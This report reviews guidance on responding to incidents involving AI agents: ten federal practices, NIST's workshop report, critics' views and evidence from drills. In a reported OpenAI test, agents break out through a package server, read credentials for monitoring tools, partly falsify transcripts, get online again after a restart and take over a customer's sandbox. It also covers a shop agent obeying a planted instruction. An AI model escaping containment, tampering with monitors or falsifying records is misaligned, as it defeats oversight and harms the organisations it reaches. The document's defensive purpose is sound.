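The newest guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean artificial intelligence, not a machine smarter than people. An executive order tells US executive agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the order's number as 14434 in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

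The shop's support agent is an SI agent under this usage. The change also makes related documents harder to find. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's report on its May workshop has "SI" in its title, although the workshop was about "AI".

### The ten federal practices

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA specifically mentions unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 match that description, and each practice addresses something that went wrong in them. The second column summarises the account in the National Law Review.

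| Practice | What operators should do | Related problem in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, through a monitored gateway | Agents got online through a package server |
| 2. Staff readiness | Score severity, hold drills and assess risks before starting | On-call staff knew about the message board and let the run continue |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, host machine and network | Monitors of reasoning traces mainly covered internal coding work |
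| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; attack the monitors to test them | Agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including rejected tool calls | Agents partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts evaluated |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to start stopping runs |
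| 7. Recovery | Confirm that containment works before restarting | Agents were online again within a day of the restart |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents used, including those who were not the final target | Agents used a Modal customer's sandbox as their base |
| 9. Government | Meet reporting duties; share near-misses voluntarily | Staff identified the message board two weeks before the break-in |
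| 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate | OpenAI's account was still changing five weeks after its first statement |

The close match is not surprising, because the agencies published the practices three months after the intrusion. It does not show how well the practices would work in a different kind of incident. iXBT describes them as a checklist of existing methods with no new kind of protection. That seems right for most of the table, since least privilege, drills, tamper-resistant logs and credential revocation are all older than AI agents.

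A few items are specific to AI. Operators should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it, because that software may be a language model that follows planted instructions. People should verify the key facts in an investigation, and operators should cross-check them with models from a different family. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with responders at the affected organisations. Hugging Face had to retrieve the agents' logs from a hijacked sandbox. It could have used OpenAI's transcripts from the start if either company had known they were investigating the same agents.

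ExecutiveGov reports that members of an industry task group commented on the document and that NIST also drew on its own experience testing advanced models. Expert review of this kind is useful, but it cannot show whether a team using the practices would respond faster or make fewer mistakes.

The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They also point out that the document does not discuss legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation out of court. A company should therefore consult its lawyers before writing the after-action report the document recommends.

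### The criticism that the practices neglect victims and deployers

The sharpest criticism comes from the co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar. The author reviewed recent cases in which AI laboratories' agents reached outside organisations and found that none of those organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author counts more than 80 unauthorised actions, while the laboratories have described roughly 30.

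The agencies say they wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so the document does what they intended. They say the practices may also apply to deployers, and practice 8 is meant to help victims. The criticism is therefore mostly about what else the government should publish.

Victims may have less need for new response steps than the TechRadar article suggests. Ordinary methods largely worked for Hugging Face against OpenAI's agents. Detecting the intrusion is a bigger problem, because no response playbook helps an organisation that doesn't know it has had an incident. When Anthropic contacted organisations that its test agents had reached, two of them had not detected anything, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Some of the TechRadar article's advice addresses this problem, such as keeping logs long enough to investigate a late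 warning.

Victims also have to revoke their own tokens. The federal practices ask the operator to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves out permissions that others granted the agent. The author recommends searching for anything an agent may have left behind, including new applications with access, published software packages and notes for other agents.

SC Media's commentary points out that the playbooks also neglect companies that pay for tests of AI systems. A tester may discover months after a test that its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The commentary argues that contracts should give customers the right to find out whether their tests used the faulty setup.

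The case for deployers is stronger. The shop's leak is not a control incident under the federal definition, because the agent was following a planted instruction. The shop could still use much of the document. It can limit permissions, secure its logs, pause similar agents and test its controls before a restart. It cannot preserve the model's weights, and it has no use for advice on recovery during training. The agencies have not yet sorted the practices this way for deployers, so each company has to do it alone.

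The author's objection that the monitoring practice omits identity also needs qualifying, because the document, according to ExecutiveGov, refers readers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens.

The author is Mitiga's chief operating officer and has a commercial interest in persuading deployers that they need more protection, which is a reason to check each recommendation separately. Listing every agent and revoking its old permissions are sensible steps that need no new product. Learning every agent's normal behaviour from the logs of every system it uses is far more work, and a security company could expect to sell help with it.

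### NIST's workshop report and the planned revision

NIST published Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, in November 2026. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society took part in the workshop. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the report concludes that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI.

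Participants found gaps at almost every stage. They wanted telemetry from the "reasoning layer", which records how an agent reached an action as well as the action itself. According to ExecutiveGov, they also wanted better control of the accounts that agents use, a common format for incident reports, and tabletop exercises in which agents fail. Organisations should also keep detailed records of the models, data sources, agents, identities and suppliers they depend on.

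These findings are the opinions of people who chose to attend a workshop on the subject. They are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they do not measure how often existing plans fail.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The shop's leak would come under Part A, while a faulty update that made the agent wrongly refuse refunds for a month would come under Part B.

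This division makes sense for organising guidance, but responders often can't tell in the first hour which part applies. NIST could fix this by giving both parts the same opening steps.

NIST has not committed to Part B. Without it, there would still be little federal guidance specifically for agents in ordinary commercial use that break their limits without an attacker, because the ten practices concentrate on training and evaluation. The agency also plans to review its information-sharing guide and set up a community of interest to exchange lessons and hold exercises. MeriTalk reports no deadlines for any of this.

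### The strongest case for each of the three views

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues that companies should apply the same planning cycle to new assets. The best argument for this is that responders need a plan before they know what has happened. A single plan gives them one team on call, one person who can order a shutdown and one place to report a problem, whereas a separate AI plan means they first have to decide which plan applies. The Hugging Face case supports Saul, since its responders treated the agents as an unknown intruder and removed them.

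Saul wants companies to prepare identity inventories, failure records and containment decisions in advance, and to map each AI system's data flows. In his view, the teams that respond well are the ones that "did the governance work when it was boring", not the faster ones. He expects recovery to involve the most unfamiliar people. In his abstract for NIST, he notes that the engineers who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response.

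The weakness of this view is that the cycle of preparing, detecting, responding and recovering fits almost any emergency work, so it could still apply even if most of the detailed steps had to change.

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity claims more specifically that each phase has one weakness that agents make worse. Being specific makes the claim easier to check against real cases.

| Weakness that Lambros identifies | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
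|---|---|---|
| Detection: the signals move into the model's reasoning | An agent can leak data through its usual tools and with valid keys | A network alarm caught UK AISI's agent, and reasoning traces can omit the real cause |
| Containment: responders must act on what the agent may do, not on part of the network | A copied key works from any machine | Cutting network access stopped the last agents at Hugging Face |
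| Recovery: the company needs governance evidence as well as repaired software | Tests cannot prove that a changed model is safe, so someone has to accept the remaining risk | One test can verify a fixed rule in the harness |
| Forensics: investigations collapse without records that allow a re-run | Without the full prompt, nobody can measure how often the agent would leak | Hugging Face produced a detailed timeline without such records |

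Lambros seems right about containment, and largely right about recovery when the repair involves the model. The claims about detection and forensics are too strong as general rules, although they fit a company like the shop, which wants to use its agent again.

Few people say outright that agents need a separate discipline, but Japan AISI comes close. It finds existing frameworks inadequate when nobody can observe why an AI system made a decision or control its abnormal behaviour, and it proposes judging systems by how well people can do both. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. It calls for emergency protocols because such a failure could disrupt essential services.

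The best argument for this view is that incident responders usually assume they can regain control of their own systems. If they cannot, they may need help from governments, cloud companies and other AI developers at once, which looks more like disaster planning than IT security. A different argument applies when an agent causes harm without a breach. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, includes discrimination, user error and changes in data among the unintentional causes of AI incidents. A security team has no special skill in judging whether an agent has treated customers unfairly.

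Neither argument is a reason for the shop to replace its existing plan for the leak. Its responders can still revoke the keys. For unfair refund decisions, it could keep the same incident commander and bring in people who understand refunds and consumer law.

The practical disagreement is therefore mainly about spending and staffing. Saul would start with inventories and exercises that include AI engineers. Lambros would also pay for detailed records of every run, which at the shop means recording 2,000 tickets a day. Supporters of a separate discipline would train specialist teams and agree emergency powers with outside bodies. These priorities also suit the business interests of some of the people who hold them, since Amazon sells the cloud services that many companies already use and Zenity sells security for agents.

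### Evidence from exercises and response times

There is very little evidence comparing these approaches. CISA's two exercises were about cooperation. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Sessions like these can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch off an agent, but not whether its old tokens would stop working.

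Response times from real incidents are hard to compare. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, while OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July. The two organisations had different systems, numbers of agents and warnings, so the difference in response time is weak evidence about their playbooks.

The SecRespond tests came closer to a fair comparison, because Wang and colleagues gave AI responders the same compromised servers with and without a written procedure. The procedure helped in some cases and hurt in at least one. The responders were AI models and the attacks were conventional, so the results may not apply to people investigating a compromised agent.

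Records of past incidents do not make up for what the playbooks leave out. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, writes in the workshop programme that isolated incidents reveal little about how likely they are to happen again. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity and found that the AI records often lack details of the system involved and rely on second-hand accounts. Turri recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

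A live drill could test the three views more directly. Several teams would respond to the same simulated leak in a copy of the shop's system, some using a general incident plan and others a playbook written for agents. The organisers could measure how long each team took to disable every key, how many planted notes it missed and whether the agent leaked again after the restart. Some drills should have no attacker, because the three views differ most in that case.
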